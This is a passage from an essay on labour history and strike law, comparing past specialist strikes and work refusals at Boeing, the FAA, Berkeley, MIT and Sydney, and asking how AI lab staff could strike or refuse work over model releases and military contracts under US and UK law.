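Americans are also discussing a general strike. Fire with Fire's *The Big Break* (2026) traces much of the renewed interest to Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, who has asked unions to let their contracts expire together on 1 May 2028. Each union could then strike over its own contract on the same day. Unions at several AI labs could do the same if they ever had contracts, though lab staff who expect dangerous models within two years would consider 2028 late.

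### Which conditions lab staff could meet

A strike over AI could have a demand as clear as Kapp's removal, such as "Do not release this model until an outside evaluator has finished testing it." That demand is narrow, and anyone can see whether the company has complied. A broader demand, such as "Slow down AI development," invites the kind of disagreements that split the German unions after 18 March.

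Keeping the strike short would be harder, because researchers' absence takes a long time to harm a lab. The power workers at La Canadiense needed about six weeks to win, even though they had cut off a city's electricity. A one-day strike by researchers would do a lab little harm, but it could warn politicians in the months before an election if voters already cared about the issue.

The opponents are divided, which should help. The heads of several labs have called for a slowdown, so staff who struck for a law to bring one about would be asking for something their employers say they want. But a government that opposed such a law would still be lawful, and could accuse the strikers of trying to overrule voters, as Baldwin successfully did in 1926.

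Lab staff could contribute most to a general strike by refusing specialist work. The engineers who run the models could deny a government or a company something it needs, as the bank officials did in Berlin, but on their own they would lack the protection of 12 million other people on strike. If a few hundred of them refused to work on a lawful contract, they would be easy to dismiss. They would be much safer if they refused to help overturn an election, because millions of other people would have their own reasons to stop work.

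## Strikes by specialists and refusals to build

An employer can dismiss a few hundred strikers only if it can manage without their work. In 1981 the US government managed without most of its air traffic controllers, at great expense. In 2000 Boeing gave up trying to manage without its engineers after 40 days. The controllers and engineers both struck for better terms. Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and building labourers in Sydney stopped work because they objected to what they were asked to produce. Their stoppages are closer to what some lab staff want to do.

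### Boeing's engineers

For most of its history the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA) hardly behaved like a union. Rieder's *SPEEA Union (Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace)* (2000) traces it to a few dozen Boeing engineers who organised in 1944 but thought unions were for manual workers. Before 2000 it had struck once, for a single day. A striking engineer wrote in AVweb's *The Boeing Strike* that only about 40 per cent of the engineers had joined, and that many people regarded SPEEA as the company's tame union.

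In 1999 Boeing gave its machinists a 10 per cent bonus and kept paying their health insurance. It then offered its engineers no bonus and asked them to pay part of their insurance. Members of SPEEA, the engineers' union, voted 99 per cent against the offer. A second offer dropped the insurance charge but cut life cover, and the engineers rejected it with only 51 per cent voting against. Meanwhile, Boeing's head of personnel, Jim Dagnon, had told a newspaper that engineers would no longer be "the center of the universe" at the company. Many new SPEEA members named Dagnon as their sponsor on the membership form, and membership rose to 60 per cent.

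On 9 February 2000, more than 17,000 of the 22,000 Boeing engineers and technicians represented by the union SPEEA went on strike. The union had no strike fund, and Boeing expected them back within days.

The strikers' greatest leverage was that Boeing needed some of them to approve its aircraft before delivery. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, authorises some of a manufacturer's engineers to approve work on its behalf. Braham (2000), in *Prideless In Seattle*, explained that a single aircraft could need approval from more than 50 of these engineers before Boeing could deliver it. By the union's count, 392 of the 416 in the Seattle area went on strike. The FAA sent three extra inspectors. One insider told the press that Boeing could "bring in managers to buck rivets" but not to sign the FAA's paperwork.

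The machinists' contract obliged them to cross the picket line, so they went on building aircraft that Boeing could not deliver. Boeing (2000) reported delivering 75 jets in the first quarter instead of the planned 125. The company put its lost sales for the quarter at $2.6 billion, according to Flight International. But the strike mostly delayed this income, because Boeing later caught up on deliveries. Boeing (2001) announced 489 deliveries for the whole of 2000, against an estimate of about 490.

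Even a delay can cost more than a settlement. One engineer estimated that the two sides were only about $40 million apart over a three-year contract. If Boeing had received its $2.6 billion six months late, with borrowing costs of 6 per cent a year, the delay would have cost it $78 million, nearly twice the gap, before any penalties owed to airlines.

Boeing held out for 40 days partly because of how a settlement might affect its other employees. The president of SPEEA's parent union told Braham that the federal mediator thought the company was worried about "optics", because a generous package might encourage other staff to unionise. AVweb reported that Boeing stopped charging its non-union staff for health insurance about a week after the strike. The company denied any connection, but if there was one, conceding to the strikers cost it much more than $40 million.

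In early March Boeing declared that the talks had failed and imposed its first offer on anyone who was working. Most strikers stayed out. Leaders of the AFL-CIO, which SPEEA had joined a few months earlier, then told the company that they would support the strike for as long as it lasted, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *White-collar Boeing strike sends message* (2000). The two sides agreed a deal on 17 March. Boeing dropped its cuts to benefits and guaranteed raises of at least 3 per cent a year. It also promised bonuses of up to $2,500, but WSWS (2000), a socialist news site, pointed out that most of the bonus depended on deliveries and that the machinists had received an average of $4,400 up front. CBS News reported that more than 70 per cent of voters accepted the deal. Since 9,660 of the 13,440 eligible members voted, about half the membership voted for it.

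The engineers had also hoped to regain a voice in the company's decisions. According to KNKX's *Did the Boeing engineers' strike of 2000 succeed in the long run?*, managers started asking employees what they needed, and by 2006 surveys found much more trust in the company. But senior executives had meanwhile decided to outsource much of the design and production of Boeing's next airliner, the 787, which proved an expensive mistake. Although the engineers could stop nearly every delivery, they had not gained a say in how Boeing designed its aircraft. This is only weak evidence that they couldn't have won one, because the formal dispute was over pay and benefits.

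SPEEA now gets results without striking. In August 2026 its members rejected a contract and authorised a strike. Boeing advertised for contract engineers to cover for them, but a strike could still have delayed certification of the 737 MAX 10 and the 777-9, which were already late (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing Posts Contractor Jobs As Labor Dispute Escalates*). Less than three weeks after the vote, Boeing raised its offer from 29.4 per cent over four years to 36.3 per cent, by the union's estimate (McIntosh, 2026, *Engineers reach new agreement with Boeing*). The engineers accepted it by 7,895 votes to 3,780 (KIRO 7, 2026, *SPEEA members approve Boeing contracts with 10% raises after rejecting earlier offer*). Boeing's managers had good reason to believe the threat because they knew what had happened in 2000.

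### Air traffic controllers

America's air traffic controllers, whom the FAA employed directly, looked even harder to replace than Boeing's engineers. The FAA had 13,200 fully qualified controllers in July 1981, and a new one took four to five years to qualify, McLure (1986) told Congress in *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities*.

Their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), wanted a $10,000 raise, a four-day, 32-hour week and full pensions after 20 years. The FAA estimated that the union's final demands would cost $681 million, according to Time's *Turbulence in the Tower*. That was about 17 times the cost of a settlement that PATCO's president, Robert Poli, had tentatively accepted and its members had rejected.

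Nearly 13,000 air traffic controllers walked out on 3 August 1981. Federal law forbids government employees to strike, and President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz, in *More Than a Labor Dispute*, report that about 1,650 did. "I thought Reagan was bluffing," said one of those who stayed out. Reagan dismissed all 11,350 of them and banned them from working for the FAA again.

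The FAA had spent at least two years preparing. It put about 3,000 supervisors, many of whom already handled traffic at busy times, on the radar screens alongside 2,000 controllers who had not struck and 900 military controllers. A Reagan official recalled helping to bring back retired controllers (KENW, 2021), while the FAA hurried students through training. Everyone worked up to 60 hours a week during the first month.

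The FAA also reduced the workload. It told airlines to cut their schedules, by as much as half at the busiest airports, and kept many small aircraft out of the controlled system. It spread the remaining flights evenly through the day. This meant it needed far fewer controllers, because it had previously staffed each centre for its busiest hours. With no rush to handle, one controller could look after airspace that two had shared. The number of fully qualified controllers fell by 74 per cent, to about 3,400, yet the FAA had to reduce traffic by only about 20 per cent. These figures suggest that an employer can do much to prevent the industrial standstill that Veblen expected a few striking technicians to cause.

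The FAA kept planes flying, but rebuilding its workforce took far longer. It did not lift its last special restrictions until December 1983. More than 45,000 people had applied for training within four weeks of the strike, but only 58 per cent of those hired passed the academy course, and more failed later. In September 1990, nine years after the dismissals, the agency still had about 2,400 fewer fully qualified controllers than before the strike, according to *Limited Success Rebuilding Staff and Finalizing Aging Aircraft Plan*, a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits the government for Congress. In 1986 GAO had warned that the system was less safe than before the strike and recommended limiting traffic again. McCartin, in *The US Is Facing a Growing Air Safety Crisis*, argues that the damage continued for decades because the replacements were hired together and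 so reached retirement together.

*Getting Organized*, an article in the film editors' union magazine CineMontage, puts the cost of training replacement controllers at $2 billion. The two sides were $534 million apart when the strike began. On those figures, Neil Chamberlain's ratio of the cost of disagreeing to the cost of agreeing was nearly 4 in the controllers' favour, even without counting the airlines' losses, but Reagan still refused their demands.

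The $534 million leaves out what a concession might have led to. Other federal employees would have learned that an illegal strike could win a large raise. McCartin adds that Reagan and his advisers wanted to show observers at home and abroad that he was not to be trifled with. Lab executives would make a similar calculation about a military contract. If they expected staff to make another demand every few months, they might accept a $600 million loss rather than give up a $300 million contract.

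Butterworth and colleagues say the public had little sympathy for strikers who already earned well above the average, while McCartin writes that the public favoured rehiring most of them. Many people may have disapproved of the strike but still thought a lifetime ban was too harsh. AI researchers earn far more than the controllers did, so a strike for higher pay would probably be even less popular. A strike over surveillance or weapons would be harder to dismiss as greed.

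Reagan's example encouraged other employers. The Intercept (2021) contrasts 187 strikes in 1980 with 40 in 1988, evidently counting only large ones. Unions were already losing members and a deep recession began in 1981, so the dismissals explain only part of the fall. Alan Greenspan, as chair of the Federal Reserve, later praised the dismissals for giving weight to private employers' right to fire workers at their own discretion. Reagan used a different law from the one that covers replacing strikers in private American companies. Within five years, the FAA's new controllers were organising over long hours, old equipment and dictatorial managers, much the same complaints as the dismissed controllers had, and they went on to form another union.

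Unlike Boeing, the FAA could change its own rules. With permission from the government's personnel office, it roughly halved the time a controller needed to qualify. Boeing could not decide that an aircraft needed 10 signatures instead of 50. AI labs are mostly in the FAA's position. They largely choose which tests a model must pass and who approves its release, so managers can shorten the process if the evaluators strike. A law requiring qualified evaluators to sign off on each model would give evaluators something like the power of Boeing's engineers, though much would depend on whether the lab could hire others to sign.

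### The union at the Berkeley Radiation Laboratory

During the Second World War, the US government stopped physicists from unionising a nuclear weapons laboratory before they had called a strike. The Federation of Architects, Engineers, Chemists and Technicians was a small left-wing union affiliated with the CIO. In 1943 several young physicists were recruiting for it at the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, where Ernest Lawrence's staff were developing a way to separate uranium for the atomic bomb. They included Rossi Lomanitz, who was 21, and David Bohm, who later became famous for his interpretation of quantum mechanics.

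Security officers had some good reasons to worry about people around the union. An FBI microphone in the home of a local Communist organiser had picked up a visitor passing on information about the project. Agents believed the visitor was Joseph Weinberg, a physicist in the same circle as Lomanitz and Bohm, though no court ever convicted him. George Eltenton, a chemist at Shell's nearby laboratory and an active member of the union, had tried to get secrets for the Soviet Union. But officials also treated the union's presence in the laboratory as a danger in itself.

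Lomanitz had just been offered a more responsible job when his draft board cancelled his exemption from military service. Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who by then ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, both tried to keep him, but the army drafted him. Another organiser, Max Friedman, lost his job. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, raised the union campaign with President Franklin Roosevelt, who asked Philip Murray, the head of the CIO, to stop it, and Murray did so.

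Secrecy took away most of the ways a union would normally fight back. The National Labor Relations Board could have held hearings on who belonged in the bargaining unit, but witnesses would have had to describe what the laboratory's staff did. The organisers also could not explain to the public why the government was so anxious about a few physicists. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, so removing a handful of them hardly slowed it down. There is no good evidence that the organisers, who were trying to form an ordinary union, wanted to slow it down.

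Bohm and Lomanitz remained under suspicion after the war. In 1949 they refused to answer a congressional committee's questions, and the government prosecuted both for contempt of Congress. Courts acquitted them, but Princeton did not renew Bohm's appointment and he left for Brazil. Lomanitz spent years in manual jobs.

A modern government would find it harder to draft an organiser. But it could withdraw the security clearance that people need for classified work, and American courts rarely question such decisions. Google's agreement with the Pentagon covers classified work, so the employees who know most about how the military uses Google's models could be the least able to object in public. Managers could also give such work to a small group of staff who approve of it, which would leave other employees with no specific task to refuse.

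### A day without research at MIT

The scientists who stopped work at MIT on 4 March 1969 had much more freedom, and they used it to attack military research openly. Graduate students had proposed stopping research for a day to protest against the misuse of science, above all in the Vietnam War. About 50 faculty members signed a statement of support. They wanted to turn research away from military technology and towards environmental and social problems.

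Students and staff spent the day at talks and panels on disarmament, the war and the responsibilities of scientists. Around 30 other universities also held events. But much of MIT worked as usual, and losing a day of experiments did it almost no harm. The stoppage was a large public meeting and should be judged as one. Some of the faculty behind it founded the Union of Concerned Scientists, which still campaigns on nuclear weapons and the environment but doesn't bargain with employers.

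The pressure on MIT grew over the following months. Its Instrumentation Laboratory had designed the guidance system for the Apollo spacecraft and was working on guidance for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. MIT set up a panel to review this laboratory and the Lincoln Laboratory, which also did military research. In November several hundred protesters blocked an entrance to the Instrumentation Laboratory until police in riot gear cleared them. The following year MIT decided to give up control of the Instrumentation Laboratory.

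In 1973 the laboratory separated from MIT and became an independent non-profit, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory. It kept its expertise and its navy work, and later designed guidance for the Trident missile. MIT kept the Lincoln Laboratory. The protesters had changed who ran one weapons laboratory but not what it made. Similarly, Google's withdrawal from Project Maven changed the Pentagon's supplier but did not end the project.

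Congress changed military research more directly in late 1969, when it barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a military purpose. This moved some basic science out of the military budget but did not restrict weapons research. Campus protest was one of several influences on the measure. Its sponsor, Senator Mike Mansfield, had his own objections to the Pentagon's role in funding science.

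The scientists probably had most influence as experts, since the Pentagon could ignore one day's absence from the laboratory. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the atomic bomb, criticised the government's plan for defences against ballistic missiles in his talk at MIT, and many other physicists joined him. In August 1969 the plan survived a challenge in the Senate by a single vote, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. Nobody can say how much the physicists contributed, but senators couldn't easily ignore people who had built the weapons.

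### Sydney's green bans

Some lab staff now want control over what their employers build, and the New South Wales branch of the Builders Labourers' Federation came closest to having it. Between 1971 and 1975, its members refused to work on more than 40 projects that residents or the union considered harmful. The union estimated that these refusals held up about 3 billion Australian dollars' worth of development.

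The first ban protected Kelly's Bush, a small piece of woodland by Sydney Harbour where the developer A. V. Jennings planned to build expensive houses. Thirteen local women who had tried lobbying politicians asked the union for help in June 1971, and its leaders told them to show that the neighbourhood agreed. About 600 people came to a public meeting and asked for a ban. Jennings said that it would build with non-union labour. It gave up after labourers on one of its office projects across the harbour said that if it touched a single tree at Kelly's Bush, they would leave the half-finished office block as a permanent monument.

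Builders' labourers dug foundations, demolished old buildings, put up scaffolding and poured concrete. A man could learn much of this in weeks, so their skills were far easier to replace than those of air traffic controllers. But Sydney was in a building boom, and contractors were short of workers. The union had about 11,000 members and had spent years getting non-members off the city's sites, partly through a hard strike over pay in 1970. A developer could find people able to do the work, but few who were willing to do it and could get past everyone else on the site. The labourers were also usually the first to start on a project, so a ban could stop it before anyone else arrived.

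A ban also cost members much less than a strike, because they refused one job and went on earning wages at another. They could keep a site empty for years this way, whereas Boeing's striking engineers ran short of money within weeks.

The union's rule that residents should ask for a ban helped protect it from the charge that a few militants were running the city. Middle-class families who had never supported a strike defended a union with Communist leaders. The alliance also included poor tenants, and bans helped save low-rent housing in Woolloomooloo and much of The Rocks, the oldest part of Sydney, where the state government had planned office towers. But the union sometimes acted without a request from residents, as in 1973, when it stopped work at Macquarie University after a college expelled a gay student. Even people who supported the bans on office towers could question whether builders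 should have a say in university discipline.

Developers and the state eventually replaced the union itself. In 1974 employers persuaded an industrial court to cancel the federation's legal registration. The federation's national leader, Norm Gallagher, was a political rival of Jack Mundey, who had led the New South Wales branch for most of the green bans. Later that year Gallagher set up a new branch in Sydney, and employers cooperated by hiring only its members. The building boom had ended by then, and men who stayed loyal to the old branch could not get work. In March 1975 the old branch's leaders gave up and advised members to join Gallagher's branch, which then expelled many of them.

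Gallagher dropped many of the bans, but the development plans for several sites had already fallen through. In the late 1970s the state government passed heritage and planning laws that gave residents some of the influence they once had to seek from the union. It bought Kelly's Bush for the public in 1983.

### Who could be replaced

| Case | Who took part | Could the employer manage without them? | Main demand | Result |
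|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2000 | More than 17,000, for 40 days | Hardly, because few others could legally approve aircraft | Pay and benefits | Boeing met most demands |
| Air traffic controllers, 1981 | Nearly 13,000 | Yes, with less traffic and at great cost | Pay, hours and pensions | Reagan dismissed 11,350 |
| Berkeley, 1943 | A few organisers | Easily | An ordinary union | The government stopped the campaign |
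| MIT, 1969 | About 50 faculty signatories, with students and others, for a day | It had no need to | Less military research | One laboratory left MIT and continued its work |
| Green bans, 1971–5 | A union of about 11,000 | Not while the union controlled the sites | Limits on what to build | More than 40 bans, some with permanent results |

In these five cases, the employer's ability to manage without the workers predicts the result better than the workers' demands do. The two groups that employers could not replace made substantial gains, one over pay and the other over the product. The other three mostly lost. Five cases can't prove a rule, and these also differed in other ways. The controllers were breaking the law, for example, and the Berkeley campaign took place during a world war.

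Skill was a poor predictor of who could be replaced. The controllers lost their jobs despite years of training, while labourers who needed only weeks of it held up construction in large parts of Sydney. The signatures at Boeing and the union's control of sites in Sydney stopped employers from using substitutes who might have been capable of the work. AI researchers are highly skilled, but no similar barrier stops their employers from replacing them.

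Workers who make demands about the product also face the risk that the customer will get it from somebody else. Boeing's engineers did not face this risk, since they were happy for the aircraft to be built. Sydney's labourers faced little risk, because nobody can move a piece of harbourside woodland to another city. The Pentagon can buy from another lab, so a ban on military work would need to cover several labs to be as effective as a ban on one building site was in Sydney.

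### What this means for a research strike

The experience of the controllers suggests that a research strike would cause less delay than the strikers expected. In the hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers, a month's strike by 600 of them delayed the next model by a month and cost $600 million. But managers could do as the FAA did and cancel minor projects, return to technical work themselves and put the remaining 400 researchers on the main model. If this kept the project going at 80 per cent of its normal speed, the model would slip by only six days and the strike would cost $120 million. The ratio of the strike's cost to the cost of cancelling the $300 million military contract would fall from 2 to 0.4, and the researchers would have to stay out for two and a half months to raise it to 1.

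Managers couldn't keep this up for ever, because the minor projects include ideas for later models and tired people make mistakes. If the strikers included most of those who know how to run a very large training run, 80 per cent would be far too optimistic. A delay is also a bigger risk for a lab than it was for Boeing. Most of Boeing's customers waited because Airbus, its one large rival, could not quickly build another 50 jets. A company that uses an AI model can often switch to a competitor's the same day.

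How long the strikers can hold out matters as much as the delay. Google has far more money than its researchers, and an employer that fears a long series of demands may hold out even when settling would be cheaper. Sydney's method partly avoids this problem. Researchers could refuse to work on one military project, continue with everything else, and keep refusing for years without losing pay. Managers would need to replace them only on that project, so the refusal would work only if nearly everyone qualified to do the work joined in. It would also help if people outside the lab had asked for the refusal, as the residents of Kelly's Bush did.

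DeepMind's organisers have thought instead about holding back research in secret. Before 1981, the air traffic controllers had some success with a partly hidden method, holding slowdowns and sick-outs in at least six years between 1968 and 1978. Another slowdown, at Chicago's O'Hare airport in August 1980, cost airlines nearly $1 million in fuel in one day. By then the controllers had one of the best pension schemes in the country, partly because of the slowdowns. Everybody knew that the controllers were responsible and what they wanted, but managers found it hard to punish people who said they were only following the safety rules.

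Lab staff could slow work down in a similar way by insisting on every test and review that their company has publicly promised. Managers would have to either accept the delay or tell employees, probably in writing, to skip a safety check. This would put the most pressure on a lab that has promised a great deal and usually takes shortcuts, and would hardly delay a lab that already keeps its promises.

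## What American and British strike law allows

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Unions for AI safety?* proposed that staff at AI companies in several countries coordinate slowdowns or strikes. Suppose staff at three labs, each headquartered in California with an office in London, stop work on the same morning and promise to return when each company pauses training of its next model. They would have weak legal protection in both countries because their demand concerns the employer's product, not their own jobs.

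American lawyers distinguish protected, unprotected and unlawful strikes. An employer may not dismiss people for joining a protected strike. People who join an unprotected strike break no law, but their employer may dismiss them. If a strike is unlawful, a court may also order the union to stop it and sometimes to pay damages.

### Who may strike in the United States

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the Act. The NLRB's *The Right to Strike* cites a 1962 Supreme Court case in which non-union workers walked out because their workplace was too cold. The Court agreed that the employer could not fire them for walking out.

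Supervisors have no such right. The act lists twelve powers, including hiring, disciplining, rewarding and assigning work. Anyone who uses independent judgment to exercise even one of them for the employer is a supervisor, whatever their job title. A team lead who decides colleagues' bonuses would count, but one who plans experiments and reviews code probably would not. The board ruled in *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006) that directing other people's work makes someone a supervisor only if the employer holds them accountable for how well the others do that work.

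The law also excludes managers who set company policy. But in *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court noted that the National Labor Relations Board treats engineers who lead project teams as ordinary employees. Many team leads at AI labs could therefore strike, though a lab could weaken a union by giving more of them a real say in hiring or pay.

Two other rules make it harder to form an industrial union of everyone at a lab. The board may not put professionals in a bargaining unit with other staff unless most of the professionals vote for it. It also may not certify a union to represent security guards if that union admits other workers. Researchers and guards could still cooperate, and an employer could voluntarily recognise a union that includes both, but the board could not order it to.

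### Whether a training run is a working condition

In the US, an employer must bargain with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The leading case on the limits of that phrase is the Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981). A cleaning company was losing money on its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home, which had halved the company's weekly fee to $250. In July 1977, four months after the cleaners there voted for a union, the company told about 35 of them that their jobs would end in three days. It refused the union's request for a delay to negotiate.

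The Court decided that the company had to bargain over the effects of leaving the nursing home, but not over the decision to leave. It explained that Congress had not expected a union to become "an equal partner in the running of the business enterprise". The justices drew on a 1964 opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which placed decisions about investment and the basic scope of a business at the "core of entrepreneurial control". The Court also gave product type and design as examples of decisions with only an indirect effect on employment. If a company does not have to negotiate over a decision that puts 35 people out of work, a lab almost certainly does not have to negotiate over whether to train a model.

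A union may still ask for a pause, and the lab may agree to one in an enforceable contract. But the union may not insist on a pause to the point where talks break down, so in practice it may not strike for one. Staff without a union have no duty to bargain, but their walkout must still concern their interests as employees. In a 2007 case about a Massachusetts school bus company, the board protected drivers who had complained to the school authorities about their own working conditions, but not those who had raised only the children's safety. A researcher who strikes because a model might harm the public is in much the same position as the second group of drivers.

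Staff could make a better case by arguing that the model may replace them. In 1964 the Supreme Court decided that a manufacturer had to bargain before it replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees doing the same work in the same plant. A lab that planned to save on salaries by giving researchers' work to AI agents would be doing something similar. A union could demand negotiations over that plan and strike if the talks failed. The lab would reply that it was training the model for its customers, so the union would need evidence of how the lab meant to use the model internally.

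The act also protects people who stop work because of abnormally dangerous conditions at their workplace. Employees who think a model could kill everyone, including them, might try to rely on this. But courts require objective evidence of an immediate danger at the workplace, such as bad ventilation in a paint shop, and are unlikely to accept a forecast about a future model.

### Permanent replacement

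American employers can permanently replace workers who strike over pay, even when the law protects the strike. The rule comes from *NLRB v. Mackay Radio & Telegraph Co.* (1938). When telegraph operators in San Francisco went on strike, the company brought in operators from its offices in other cities. After the strike failed, it refused to take back several strikers because of their union activity, and the Court ruled against it for that reason. But the Court also said that an employer need not dismiss replacements to make room for returning strikers. American employers have relied on that remark ever since, although the Court did not need it to decide the case.

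Replaced strikers are still legally employees. Under a 1968 National Labor Relations Board ruling, they have first claim on suitable vacancies once they offer to return. This right is more useful at a growing lab that constantly loses people to rivals than at a factory that is cutting jobs. A federal rule also prevents foreign researchers from losing a work visa solely for joining a strike.

An employer may not permanently replace people who strike over its breach of labour law. If a lab illegally dismissed an organiser and colleagues walked out in protest, the strikers could demand their jobs back even if the lab had to dismiss their replacements. An employer can avoid this kind of strike by obeying labour law.

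### Research strikes and slowdowns

American law would not protect the research strike that DeepMind's organisers have considered. JD Supra's *The NLRB Confirms that Intermittent Strikes in Furtherance of the Same Goal* explains that people who withhold part of their work while claiming to be working would be paid for time when they were really on strike. In *Elk Lumber* (1950), the National Labor Relations Board let a company dismiss men who had loaded railway wagons more slowly after a pay cut. Engineers who insisted on unnecessary safety reviews to delay a model would also risk dismissal.

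Staff could instead stop work completely for one day every fortnight. The board does not protect this either if the strikes are part of a plan to stop, return and stop again for the same goal. It confirmed this in a 2019 case about short strikes at Walmart. Burr & Forman's *NLRB Confirms that Intermittent Strikes in Furtherance of an Unchanging Goal* quotes the board's definition of a genuine strike, in which employees fully withhold their labour until they win or give up.

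Sharon Block, a Harvard labour law specialist, criticised the Walmart ruling as especially harmful to low-paid shop and fast-food workers. She noted that the act forbids reading it as diminishing the right to strike. *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices*, a Columbia Law Review note, also explains that the restrictions came from judges and the board. Researchers could afford a long strike more easily than Walmart staff, so the rule burdens them less.

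The NLRB General Counsel (2016), the board's chief prosecutor, drafted an argument for protecting repeated strikes over one dispute, but even this proposal would not have covered a secret research strike. Staff would have had to stop work completely each time and make sure the employer knew why, and their strikes could not have been so short and frequent that they amounted to a slowdown.

Staff who walk out openly must also take reasonable care of the employer's property. In *Glacier Northwest v. Teamsters* (2023), drivers had left wet concrete in their lorries at the start of a strike, and the Supreme Court allowed the company to sue their union in a state court. Engineers who abandoned a large training run without saving a copy of the model could prompt a similar claim. They would be safer if they saved its progress and told managers how to restart the run, though this would reduce the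 strike's effect.

Publicly criticising an employer is also risky. In 1953 the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians whose leaflets attacked the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their contract dispute. Lab staff who called their employer's model dangerous would be better protected if they tied the criticism to a dispute over their own working conditions.

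### The dockers' boycott and the Pentagon

American law also bans secondary boycotts, which put pressure on one company because of a dispute with another. The NLRB's strike guidance gives the example of a strike to make one employer stop doing business with another. A union may still ask the employer to stop.

The ban applies even when the union has no economic motive. In January 1980 Thomas Gleason, president of the International Longshoremen's Association, told its members to stop handling Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. Dockers on the east and Gulf coasts complied, and Allied International, which imported Soviet wood products, sued the union. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in an opinion by Justice Lewis Powell, that the boycott was illegal. Townsend's *US dockers liable in Soviet boycott* reports that the union faced heavy damages.

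A strike to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract could violate the same rule, because its purpose would be to end business between an employer and a customer. The union would argue that its dispute was with Google over what Google makes, whereas the dockers had no dispute with the importer. No court has settled this question for AI staff. They would have a stronger legal case if they demanded the right not to do the military work themselves.

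The dockers did better in another case. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals Inc. v. International Longshoremen’s Association et al* describes their refusal to load acid bound for the Soviet Union onto three ships. The employer sought a court order to make them work, but the US Supreme Court refused because a 1932 law sharply limits such orders in labour disputes, including politically motivated ones. A lab might therefore be unable to get a quick court order against a political strike but still be able to dismiss the strikers or sue their union.

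Strikes meant to change the law, rather than the employer's conduct, have little protection in the United States. In 2008 the labour board's general counsel advised that employers may apply their ordinary attendance rules to people who leave work for political advocacy. Lab staff who walked out for a day to support a bill on AI testing could therefore face discipline. They would probably be protected if they demonstrated in their own time and the bill affected their jobs.

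Sympathy strikes have a stronger claim to legal protection. The NLRB's *Important information about strikes* confirms that they can be protected, but warns that a no-strike clause in the strikers' own contract can remove the protection. Researchers without a union contract could probably refuse to cross a picket line of striking guards. They would be at greater legal risk if they organised a strike to make the lab replace the guards' contractor. They could argue in their defence that the lab was a joint employer of the guards, but the NLRB has revived a rule that makes this harder to prove.

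### Eighty days

Since 1947, the US president has been able to ask a federal court to stop a strike for up to 80 days if it affects all or much of an industry and threatens national health or safety. Dwight Eisenhower used this power in 1959 against a strike by half a million steelworkers, and the Supreme Court upheld the order because the strike was delaying steel for military projects.

A strike at three frontier labs would fit this law better than a strike at one. Government lawyers could point to the military's use of the labs' models, although the strikers would answer that models already in service kept working. The eighty-day order would last long enough for the labs to finish many training runs. The staff could then resume a protected strike, but the model they wanted to stop might already exist. The order could not prevent individuals from resigning.

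### The labour board in late 2026

Staff who think an employer has punished them illegally must complain to the US National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which has become less friendly to unions. *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* (Wiessner, 2026) reported that the Senate approved a third Republican member on 7 August. By tradition, the board needs three votes to overturn a precedent. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the new majority overturned its first precedent on 23 September, removing rules that had given employees some leeway for outbursts during protected activity.

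In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, the board's general counsel, Carey (2026), listed 13 areas in which she had asked or intended to ask the board to reconsider its precedents. One precedent allows the board to order an employer to bargain with a union if the employer breaks the law seriously enough to spoil an election. Another, which OnLabor (2023) described as broadening the range of protected activity, matters most to a single employee who complains in a meeting on behalf of colleagues. A strike by hundreds of people is clearly collective with or without that precedent. Carey's list does not include intermittent strikes, so the rule that leaves them unprotected looks secure. Until the board rules, its officials must apply existing law.

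Enforcement has also been slow. President Trump dismissed a Democratic member in 2025, which left the board for nearly a year without enough members to decide cases. Carey wrote in August that staff had since finished investigating more than 9,000 old cases, but Amazon, SpaceX and other companies are still challenging the board's procedures as unconstitutional. A researcher fired illegally by a lab might wait years for a final ruling and back pay, which would do little to help stop a model due next spring.

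Unions sometimes withdraw a strong case to avoid setting a bad precedent. According to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*, a labor board official found in September that 436 student resident assistants at Stanford could vote on a union. The union withdrew on 5 October, the day before the planned election, because it feared that the board would use Stanford's appeal to take bargaining rights away from student workers everywhere. A union at one AI lab could face the same choice if its case depended on whether team leads were supervisors.

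Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer, is more hopeful and thinks a union at an AI lab is possible. In ordinary contract bargaining, a union could demand that the lab dismiss people only for good cause, help foreign staff with their visas, and let shares continue to vest during a strike. These are all plainly terms of employment, so the union could lawfully strike for them. Winning them would also make a later strike less risky.

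### The same strike in Britain

A British union that calls a strike is asking members to break their employment contracts, and the employer could normally sue the union for this. A 1992 act gives the union immunity if it holds a proper ballot, gives notice and has a trade dispute with the strikers' own employer. The dispute must be "wholly or mainly" about subjects such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work. The union does not need to be recognised, so Unite and the CWU could ballot their members at DeepMind while their application for recognition is pending.

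Recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee would give the unions a right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google could also agree to discuss military contracts, but the procedure would not require it to.

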